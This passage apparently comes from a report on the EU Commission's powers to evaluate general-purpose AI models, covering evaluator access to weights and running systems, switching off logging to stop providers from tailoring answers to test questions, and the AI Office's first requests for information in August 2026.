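- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it is running

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the company must not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also order the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions and correct only the answers to those.

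The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. With access to weights and a running system, the Commission's experts could trace circuits, use gradients and change activations. They could also train a copy further if the access terms allowed it. The list does not include the training data, which the Commission would need to train a comparable model itself. The Commission can demand documents and other information under a separate power.

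These powers belong to the Commission, so a person who wants to know why a chatbot treated them in a particular way has to rely on the narrower rights to an explanation that applied in the Austrian phone case.

The AI Office began by sending formal written questions, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq. One set covered safety, security and independent testing, and the other covered copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can move on to an evaluation. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.
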